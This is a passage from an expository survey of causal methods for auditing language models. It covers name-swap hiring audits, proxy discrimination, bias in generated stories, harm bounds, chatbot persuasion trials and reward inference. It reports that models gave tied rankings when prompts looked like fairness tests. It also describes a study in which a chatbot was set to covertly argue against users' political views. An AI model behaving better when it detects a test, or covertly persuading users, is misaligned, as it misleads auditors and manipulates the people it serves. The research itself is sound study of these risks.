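An average gap can also understate how often the name changes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3 points, but it answered differently for the two names in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It therefore chose only the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and only the white name in about 1,460. As in the coin example, opposite effects on different applicants partly cancel in the average, but here the auditor can count them. Some of these answers might also have changed if the auditor had swapped one white name for another, so comparing names within each group would show how much of the 15% is related to race.

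### When the test affects the result

In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that the same models favored minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field they combined 12 profiles with 40 names, then asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applicants.

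The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the estimated gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

The largest ranking penalty in the charity study was 0.067 positions. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty above 0.052 positions in hiring. The smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so in those two areas they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

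The order of the list affected rankings at least as much as the names did. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standardized units, this is about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference could be due to chance.

When four applications were identical except for names that signaled different races, the models always ranked them equally. This could mean that the models were fair, or that they behaved better because the prompt looked like a test. But they also ranked applications equally when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood. In both cases, when later asked what the request was for, the models described a fairness or bias test in 89% of their answers. Otherwise identical applications and recognizable tests always occurred together, so the experiment can't show which caused the ties.

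To avoid this problem, the researchers also built rankings from applications of different quality. Each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so comparing many rankings could still isolate the effect of the name. With this design, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers described a fairness test.

Using only a subset of the requests can easily upset this balance. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring requests, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. Among identical applications, the difference was about 0.01.

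The two audits are hard to compare directly because they used different profiles and prompts. Both include Qwen3.5-397B, which favored Black names by about 1 point in the first audit, but the second reports a yes-or-no result pooled over five models.

### What a name conveys

A name can suggest age and social class as well as race and sex. Names go in and out of fashion, so an American applicant called Linda is probably older than one called Madison. Parents of different social classes also tend to choose different names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from these class associations, and that names also differ in how foreign they seem.

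Suppose a model invites 60% of applicants with middle-class white names, 57% of those with working-class white names, and 56% of those with working-class Black names. The gap between white and Black applicants is 4 points or 1 point, depending on which white names the auditor uses. Testing several names per group, and asking people what age and class they associate with each, would let the auditor report both figures. Choosing between the figures raises the earlier question of whether assumptions about class are part of perceiving race. Age is easier to control because the auditor can state the same age in both profiles, as Gao and colleagues did.

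A name may also convey too little. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measures how often models inferred that a user was Black from different cues.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Context of the conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

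If a name conveys race only 10% of the time and has no other influence, a gap of 0.5 points between names would correspond to a 5-point effect of inferred race. This estimate may be wrong, because a model's answers may reflect associations with a name even when the model doesn't assign the person a race. But it shows why a small gap between names is weak evidence that a model would ignore race if race were stated or otherwise clear.

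Models may respond more carefully when race is stated outright, so an explicit label is not always the better test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. Auditors therefore have to say which cue they tested. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for what names signal, not for people's true demographics.

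### From a test prompt to a real decision

These audits use short, standardized prompts, while a company might add a description of its culture, its hiring criteria and instructions from a manager. Vohra and Ravikiran report that disparities between groups in the charity study grew several times larger when Lukk disguised the test. A model that passes an obvious test may therefore fail inside a product. Courts also have to consider the product. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face a class action over alleged discrimination by its screening tools.

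The effect on applicants also depends on how the firm uses the output. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed in groups A and B, with the same spread but a mean 0.05 standard deviations lower in A. If the firm interviews everyone above group B's median, it interviews 48% of A and 50% of B. If it raises the cutoff so that it interviews only the top 1% of B, it interviews about 0.87% of A, a rate about an eighth lower. A recruiter who reads the scores might correct the gap or add to it, and the auditor can find out only by studying recruiters as well as the model.

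### Proxy discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues give a formal account of what it means for a name to affect a prediction. They separate the protected attribute from its proxies, which are variables such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. The attribute influences a proxy, but the proxy should not affect the prediction. Their condition is that the predictor R has the same distribution whichever value an intervention gives to the proxy P. For any two values p and p′,

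P(R | do(P=p)) = P(R | do(P=p′))

This definition doesn't require anyone to imagine changing a person's race. It is also more permissive than a ban on unresolved discrimination, because it allows any influence of the protected attribute that doesn't pass through the proxy.

Swapping the name on a finished application measures only part of the effect of intervening on the name. Suppose referees write worse letters for applicants with certain names. Let P = 1 for these names and 0 for others, and let X be how favorable the letter is, with X = 7 − 2P + other causes. A model scores applicants by R = X + cP, where c is the weight it gives to the name itself. Changing P from 0 to 1 before the letter is written lowers X by 2, so the score changes by c − 2. Changing P on the finished application leaves X as it is, so the score changes by c.

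| Model | Change in score after a name swap | Change in score under do(P=1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the name (c=0) | 0 | −2 |
| Adds 2 points for the name (c=2) | +2 | 0 |

A paired test would pass the model that ignores the name and fail the one that adds 2 points, but only the model that adds 2 points is free of proxy discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that ignoring a proxy is enough if the proxy doesn't affect the model's other inputs. Here the name affects the letters, so the auditor needs to know how. The auditor can't learn this by querying the model, and can learn it from records only with causal assumptions.

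Deleting names may not hide a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) could detect applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés that contained no identifying details.

To study such indirect influences, the auditor needs inputs in which other details vary with the protected attribute as they do in the population. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built about 60,800 résumés for five occupations from population statistics. They split the effect of a protected attribute on a model's score into one part that runs through job-related qualifications and another that runs through demographic proxies. They tested four language models and four models that also process images, and found patterns of discrimination that the overall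 gaps did not show.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, create two altered versions of each record. In one, they change only the protected field. In the other, a language model also changes any features it identifies as effects of that field. They then run the predictor on the original record but replace the numbers inside one layer with those produced by an altered record. If the prediction changes, that layer carries some of the protected field's influence. This identifies effects inside the predictor, but the second kind of record is realistic only if the language model is right about how the protected field affects other features.

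### A generative model's version of the world

In the hiring audits, the model evaluated people whose details someone else had supplied. A generative model can also generate the details itself. If a user requests a story about a 24-year-old white woman that mentions her education, income and marijuana use, the model has to produce all three. Its output therefore implies something about how demographic group and age affect education and income, and how all four affect marijuana use.

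*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compares these implied mechanisms with those in survey data. In the standard fairness model, one mechanism produces group membership (A) and confounders (Z), another produces mediators (W), and a third produces the outcome (Y). An ordinary predictor replaces only the mechanism for Y, but a generative model has its own version of all three. Plečko therefore replaces the real mechanisms with the model's one at a time and recalculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects after each step.

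The formula is the one used earlier to divide a gap, except that each factor now has a label, s, that says whether it comes from the survey or the model:

E[Y(a, W(a′)) | A=a″] = Σ_{z,w} E^{s_Y}[Y | A=a, Z=z, W=w] · P^{s_W}(W=w | A=a′, Z=z) · P^{s_Z}(Z=z | A=a″)

For example, the auditor can take the last factor from the survey and the first two from the model, by keeping each respondent's recorded group, age and sex and having the model write a story that supplies the person's education, income and marijuana use. A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then extracts these details from the story. In a check of 140 items, 4.9% of the stories were unclear about the relevant detail. For the others, Llama's answers matched a human reader's 96.4% of the time.

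The study covers three US surveys from 2023, with the same 8,192 rows from each survey for every model.

| Survey | Groups compared | Outcome | Direct effect in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | Black or Hispanic, white | Monthly marijuana use | −3.8 ± 1.8 points |
| Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System | Black or Hispanic, white | Diabetes | +5.7 ± 2.0 points |
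| American Community Survey | Women, men | Income below $50,000 | +10.4 ± 1.9 points |

A positive number means the outcome is more common in the group named first. The ten open-weight models range from 4 to 70 billion parameters and include versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek, Ministral and Phi.

### Gemma and marijuana use

In the drug survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely to use marijuana than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income. The next table shows the effects as Gemma 3 27B gradually replaces the mechanisms. Effects are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean higher use among Black and Hispanic people.

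| Supplied by Gemma | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.8 ± 1.8 | +0.2 ± 0.7 | +1.8 ± 1.0 |
| Marijuana use | −1.8 ± 2.7 | −1.1 ± 1.2 | about +3.7 |
| Marijuana use, education and income | +4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | +6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Everything | −1.0 ± 8.3 | +1.0 ± 4.9 | +5.8 ± 8.9 |

The direct effect reverses only when Gemma also supplies education and income. These can change the direct effect because it is an average over people with different levels of both. Suppose a model's stories show no racial difference in marijuana use among graduates and a 10-point difference among everyone else. The average direct effect is 4 points if 60% of people are graduates, but 8 points if the model makes only 20% of them graduates.

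Plečko concludes that Gemma encodes a stereotype that contradicts the data. There is strong evidence that Gemma's stories differ from the survey, since the direct effects are 8.1 points apart, with a margin of error of roughly 3.4 if their errors are independent. It is less certain that the direct effect in the stories is positive. The study estimates 270 effects across its models and surveys, and even if every true effect were zero, chance would produce about one estimate this far from zero. When Gemma instead receives people's real education and income, or when it invents everything, the estimate is slightly negative and compatible with zero.

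Comparing the survey with the model requires assumptions about both. The survey relies on people to report their own drug use, and the direct effect estimated from it could reflect unrecorded differences, such as where people live. The auditor controls the facts in the prompt, but Gemma may generate education and marijuana use in the same invented story. Whether that story is about a college student could then affect both, making it a hidden common cause. This problem doesn't arise when the prompt states the education and the model supplies only marijuana use.

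### Other models and limits

Qwen 3.5 27B's results differed from the diabetes survey's even when it generated everything. The direct effect was +5.7 points in the survey and −1.8 in Qwen's stories. The indirect effect went from +2.7 to −6.3, and the spurious effect from −5.2 to −1.6. In total, diabetes was about 3 points more common among Black and Hispanic people in the survey and about 10 points less common in Qwen's stories. Most of the change in the direct effect came from Qwen's mechanism for diabetes. The indirect effect changed sign because of the mix of people Qwen described and how it generated their education, income, weight and exercise.

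Across all surveys and stages, 7% to 44% of each model's effects had the opposite sign from the survey effect, and 15% to 44% had the same sign but were larger. These shares ignore sampling error. Three of the nine survey effects were indistinguishable from zero, so an opposite sign there means little.

Models from the same developer were no more alike than expected by chance, though the test may have been too weak to detect a resemblance. Auditors therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for a larger or smaller version.

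Plečko notes several limits. The framework doesn't cover requests that run against the causal order, such as guessing someone's sex from their salary. It assumes that an auditor can give the model any combination of facts, which is harder with images because a picture may not convey a person's education. Someone also has to specify the causal graph for each new subject. Closed models were too expensive to include.

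A model can also match a survey without being fair. A model that reproduced the 10.4-point direct effect of sex on low income would be accurate. A researcher simulating the population might want that effect reproduced, but someone writing fictional applicants to test hiring software might not.

### Removing effects from generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) proposes a way for users to choose which effects remain. In one example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each person's sex and age and asks for education, employment and salary. Sex should not directly affect employment or salary, but differences that result from education may remain.

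The method has five steps:

1. A language model finds the relevant variables in the request.
2. The software estimates from survey data how these variables are distributed together.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library, or a language model proposes one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which paths to permit, and the software adjusts the survey data accordingly.
5. The software draws a complete record from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around it.

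The adjustment assumes that people keep their rank when their group changes, like the applicant at the 93rd percentile in the earlier test example. If the user removes every effect of sex on the generated variables, the model gives women of a given age the same distribution of education, jobs and salaries as men of that age have in the survey. The adjustment also works for requests that go against the causal order, such as inferring a person's sex from age, education and salary. The answer then depends only on age, so a high salary no longer makes "male" more likely.

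Permitting a path can bring back the identification problem with recanting witnesses. Permitting education doesn't cause this problem in this example because no other generated variable affects education. But if the analyst permits employment and not education, education affects salary through both permitted and forbidden paths. The data and the graph may then not be enough to determine what to remove, so the method relies on the assumption about ranks.

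Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on the same three surveys and on a simulated population with known effects. The effect they chose to remove became smaller in 169 of 176 comparisons, and in the other seven it had started at 0.76 points or less. When they removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects together, the average gap in the final outcome fell from 6.56 points in the original populations to 0.54 in the stories. Each of the three effects in the stories was at most 0.4 points on average, so the small gap did not come from large effects canceling out.

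Removal worked less well in the simulated population when education was exempt. The direct effect of sex on low salary was not exempt, but it fell only from 6.65 to 2.25 points.

These results mostly test the adjusted data, because the language model no longer determines anyone's education or salary. It only has to repeat the values it receives, and the recorded values matched in 98.7% to 99.99% of cases. A story could still describe a woman's career in a more condescending tone than a man's, and Okanović and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee text without stereotypes. The method also needs representative population data and a credible graph.

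### Training a model to ignore demographic wording

Another approach is to train the model so that irrelevant demographic details don't change its answers. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender, and sorted them by whether the difference should change the answer.

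| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the answers should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent: the answers should differ | 379 | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic: either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

They then studied reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a language model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more common. Their reward model usually scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white person than when it described a Black person. The difference averaged 0.33 for responses written for the prompt describing a white person and 0.15 for those written for the prompt describing a Black person.

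This type of training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a constant preference for white prompts would not affect it. But the two averages differ, which means responses did relatively better with the prompt they were written for. Training therefore encourages the model to tailor its answers to race even when race is irrelevant. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made responses more helpful and also increased the differences between groups.

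The most successful remedy compares answers under a single prompt. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ responses to them, r the reward, and τ an operation that swaps the demographic words in a response. Training adds a penalty based on

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

If x describes a woman and x′ a man, the first term shows whether the answers written for the man, once rewritten to refer to a woman, score as well as the answers written for the woman. The second term makes the reverse comparison.

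A panel of three language models gave this method the highest ratings for open-ended answers. Like the other remedies in the study, it slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. The starting model, which the researchers had trained on conversations that mention no people, treated the groups more equally than any later version but was unhelpful.

Another remedy made the model's word-by-word probabilities similar under both prompts. With this remedy, the model did well on benchmarks with fixed choices but worse in open-ended answers, where it inserted irrelevant demographic phrases. A yes-or-no audit can therefore miss differences in the advice people receive. These results come from one small model and from explicit labels for two races and two genders, so they may not apply when names or dialect suggest a person's race or gender.

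For the fictional applicants, a model trained for invariance would describe similar salaries for women and men, but the training would not ensure that those salaries are realistic. The method of Okanović and colleagues ties salaries to survey data and can keep differences that result from education. When a user asks for cooking instructions, there is no population to match, so invariance is the more natural goal. With either method, people must make the moral choice of which causal paths to permit or which prompts to label invariant. Demir and colleagues call their own labels contestable.

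## Can harm, influence on opinion and human values be estimated from data?

Querying a model shows how its answers change with the prompt, but not how those answers affect the people who rely on them. Someone who follows an AI system's advice may end up worse off or change their opinions. Developers also try to infer human values from the answers people choose, and then train models on the result. As with fairness, we can ask what data and assumptions would determine harm, influence and values.

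### Defining harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, the analyst has to say what would have happened instead, called the default action in the paper. For an AI adviser, the default could be no advice, a web search or a human adviser. The same advice might be harmful compared with one of these and beneficial compared with another.

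If U measures how well off a person is, the expected harm of an action is the average of

max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

and the expected benefit is the same with the two terms reversed. Both require two outcomes for the same person, only one of which ever happens.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

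| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 points | 30 points |

The last row equals the average effect on survival, and Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the average effect on U. A trial of either treatment would show survival rising from 50% to 80%. We can tell the treatments apart here only because we are told how each one works.

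### What a trial shows about harm

Suppose researchers randomly give some people an AI adviser for their finances. A year later, 60% of the people with the adviser are doing well, compared with 50% of those without it. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the trial identifies the average effect, a gain of 10 percentage points. To find the share of people the adviser harmed, we divide everyone into four types.

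| | Would do well with the adviser | Would do badly with the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well without it | a | h |
| Would do badly without it | b | n |

The trial gives a + h = 50% and a + b = 60%. The four shares add up to 100%, so h + n = 40%, and the share harmed, h, can't exceed 40%. The trial's results fit any value of h from zero (if a is 50%, b is 10% and n is 40%) to 40% (if a is 10%, b is 50% and n is zero).

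In general, if p₀ is the share who do well without the adviser and p₁ the share who do well with it, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

As with the two coin models, a larger trial would not narrow this range.

Knowing more about the participants can narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that the tightest possible bounds come from applying the formula separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics and then averaging the results. Suppose half of the participants are beginners and half are experienced investors.

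| | Beginners | Experienced investors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do well without the adviser | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Do well with the adviser | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Share harmed | 0% to 10% | 20% to 30% | 10% to 20% |

The overall success rates are the same as before, but the range for the share of people harmed has narrowed from 0–40% to 10–20%. The results now prove that the adviser harms some people, because the success rate of experienced investors falls by 20 points. They also suggest that it would be better to give the adviser only to beginners. In that case, 70% of all participants would succeed, and at most 5% would be harmed.

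Kallus proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only in extreme cases. For almost everyone whose treatment would change, the recorded characteristics must predict with certainty how they would do under at least one of the two options. An analyst can also get a single value by assuming that the adviser never makes anyone worse off, but that assumes the share is zero instead of estimating it.

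Kallus applied the method to an experiment with French jobseekers, who received either standard benefits, counseling from a public agency or counseling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. On average, replacing private counseling with public counseling had a slightly positive effect. Without information about the jobseekers, the data were consistent with this change harming nobody. With that information, the lower bound on the share of people harmed rose above zero, and so did its confidence interval. Some people who stayed unemployed with public counseling would therefore have found work with private counseling. The same was true of replacing standard benefits with either kind of counseling.

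The result can show which groups do worse on average, but not which individuals would lose out. It also relies on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This is doubtful for jobseekers, since a person who finds work through counseling may take a job that someone else would have got. Finding work within six months, like any recorded outcome, may also be a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

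### Should counterfactual harm guide decisions?

Some statisticians think decision-makers should not try to estimate this quantity. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment decisions on counterfactual outcomes "dangerously misguided". They defend standard decision theory, which compares the expected outcomes of each available treatment. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) warns that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths.

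The earlier treatments show how this can happen. Richens and colleagues propose scoring a treatment by its average U minus λ times its expected harm. Suppose a new version of treatment 2 cures 85% of patients and kills 15%, half of whom would have survived untreated. Its expected harm is 7.5%, so with λ = 1 it scores 85 − 7.5 = 77.5, compared with 80 for treatment 1. A doctor who follows the scores will choose treatment 1, and 5 more patients in every 100 will die than with treatment 2.

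Richens and colleagues would answer that it matters whether a patient dies from the disease or from the doctor's treatment, and that doctors systematically prefer treatments like the first. Data can't settle this moral disagreement, but the two sides need different amounts of data. A trial identifies survival rates, but it would only place the harm of the new treatment between 0% and 15%, and its score between 70 and 85, so it could not show whether the new treatment scores better or worse than 80.

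The two approaches may conflict less often than this example suggests. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Mueller and Pearl's defense of counterfactuals, that people will make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases whether they accept or reject counterfactual definitions.

Comparing more than two options causes another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

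| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

In one example, at least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will therefore end up prescribing weak antibiotics, even though at least two-thirds of patients do worse with them than with no treatment. Ranking the options by average outcome avoids such cycles. In this example, all three options have the same average outcome, 3.5.

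The cycle arises because the doctor counts how many people are worse off, ignores by how much, and changes the default at each step. The measure proposed by Richens and colleagues includes the size of each loss. If the default also stays fixed, each treatment has a single score, so the treatments can be ranked without a cycle. The objection is therefore weaker against uses of counterfactual harm that include the size of losses and keep the default fixed.

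*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses cases where the basic definition seems to give the wrong answer. In one, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, but rebels were about to attack the camp and kill everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, yet the drone clearly harmed them. The paper instead defines harm by whether an event caused an outcome worse than some default level of well-being. Its test for causation can hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the rebels did not kill anyone. With that fact fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bombing, so the bombing counts as a cause of their deaths.

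This definition requires someone to choose the default level, in addition to a full set of counterfactual outcomes. Beckers and colleagues consider a patient who dies after a hospital's image-reading software misses an operable tumor. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital argues that its software is more accurate overall, and that only outcomes possible under its policy of using the software are relevant. The two sides could agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

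### Influence and the choice to use a chatbot

A company might try to measure its chatbot's influence by comparing the opinions of people who discuss a policy with it and people who don't. Suppose half of a population is interested in economics, 60% of this half and 40% of the other half support the policy, and the chatbot changes nobody's mind. If 80% of the interested people and 20% of the others discuss the policy with the chatbot, then 56% of the people who discuss it support the policy, compared with 44% of the rest. The company would find a 12-point gap even though the chatbot has no effect.

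Interest in economics is a confounder, and the company would have to record and adjust for it and every other confounder. Comparing the same users' opinions before and after doesn't solve this, because the news may have changed their minds in the meantime.

Random assignment avoids both problems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, but the third also had one openly persuasive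 conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

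All the changes are in the direction the chatbot argued, and the brackets show 95% intervals. The change of 1 point is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on the scale, which is a more precise measure, was statistically significant in a one-sided test. By either measure, the covert effect was far smaller than the open one.

### Why covert persuasion had so little effect

There were few opportunities for covert persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then showed everyone in the study an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but 40% of the first group still never encountered the subject.

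The 1 point and 0.034 standard deviations are averages over everyone in that group, including people the chatbot never tried to persuade. Velez and colleagues used the assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect on people who had a persuasive conversation because of it. The assignment raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect is about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. This assumes that the assignment affected opinions only through persuasive conversations and made no one less likely to have one. The estimate is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

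The estimated effect was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the 24 hours before the final survey. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting this estimate causally, because who is in this group depends on what people did after the experiment began, which can cause post-treatment bias.

A better comparison uses participants' conversations from before the experiment. Velez and colleagues replayed these with the persuasive instructions to see how often the chatbot would have raised basic income with each participant. The third of participants with whom it would have done so most often had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with whom it would have done so least often, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. The rarity of persuasive conversations is therefore only part of the explanation. A passing mention may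 also be much less persuasive than a whole conversation. The chatbot's sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The open conversations also had an advantage because the survey measured opinions immediately afterwards. The same study gives some evidence of how quickly such effects fade. During the first four weeks, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that was either favorable or balanced. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. If the 21-point effect faded at a similar rate, it would still be much larger than the covert one after three weeks, but the study did not test this.

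These results are compatible with earlier findings that chatbots can be extremely persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Such experiments estimate how a persuasive conversation affects the people who have it. To predict a chatbot's influence in ordinary use, we also need to know how often such conversations occur and who has them.

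Experiments can also test whether advice changes how people respond to other information. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly gave about 4,000 Americans facts about past inflation, a conversation with an AI assistant, both or neither. Respondents mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to spend less. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so measuring only beliefs would have missed most of the assistant's influence.

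### From individual users to a whole society

The experiment by Velez and colleagues lasted eight weeks and covered one policy on which few people had firm views. It does not show what would happen over years of use, or whether a chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects could gradually change someone's general political outlook. The researchers expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But effects could also be larger than those they measured, because they tested deliberately restrained instructions and a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

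The effect on a whole society is different from the average effect in the trial. The trial compares people who have a persuasive chatbot with people who don't, while almost everyone around them is unaffected. If a popular chatbot slanted its answers for everyone, users would also influence each other. Suppose the chatbot directly moves each person's opinion by 1 point, and each person also moves half as far as the people around them do. The total change is then y = 1 + 0.5y, so opinion moves by 2 points. A trial with participants scattered across three states would measure only the direct effect of 1 point.

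Other reactions could reduce the effect. People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. If millions of people had the same experience, journalists might expose the company, and rivals might attract its users. Researchers could measure some of these reactions by randomly assigning whole towns instead of individuals, but they can't randomly assign a country's news media or its elections. Estimates of the effect on a whole society therefore depend on a model of how people and institutions influence each other.

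### Inferring rewards from choices

To train a language model to give answers people like, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they choose. They then usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns a reward r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

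P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

For example, if the rewards are 2 and 1, raters choose the first answer 73% of the time, so a 73% preference implies a reward difference of 1. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists assumptions under which this difference describes what people would choose if shown any given pair of answers. The main ones are positivity and no hidden confounding between what people see and what they choose.

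Even then, the data do not determine the rewards themselves. We can add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

(r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Rewards of 2 and 1 therefore fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 102 and 101, and c can differ between prompts. This doesn't matter if a developer only wants the best answer to a given prompt. But the choices can't show whether people value a good poem more than a good recipe, because no rater compares the two.

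The size of the differences also depends on an assumption about how consistently people choose. Suppose the true probability is σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))), where a higher β means that people more reliably choose the answer with the higher reward. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. So does reversing the sign of both, which would mean that people usually choose the answer they like less. The standard model rules out these alternatives by setting β to 1.

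### Preferences and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that reversing the sign is an example of a general problem. People make systematic mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how they make decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behavior. An observer sees only the behavior p(R).

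Consider someone who keeps losing at chess.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | With flawed reasoning |
| To lose | With the same flawed reasoning, but aiming for the opposite of what they want |
| To make exactly the moves they make | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By making these moves whatever they want |

All four explanations predict every move the player makes. Watching more games would not help us choose between them, even if the games included new situations, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever the player does there. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function.

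When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior. The explanations in the last two rows of the table contain little more than that, so they are among the simplest possible. The explanation in the second row is almost as simple as the one in the first, since it only adds two reversals. Preferring simpler explanations therefore favors some that nobody would accept, and barely helps distinguish what the player wants from its opposite.

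The realistic explanation is probably more complex because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is more complex but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that makes the realistic explanation very short.

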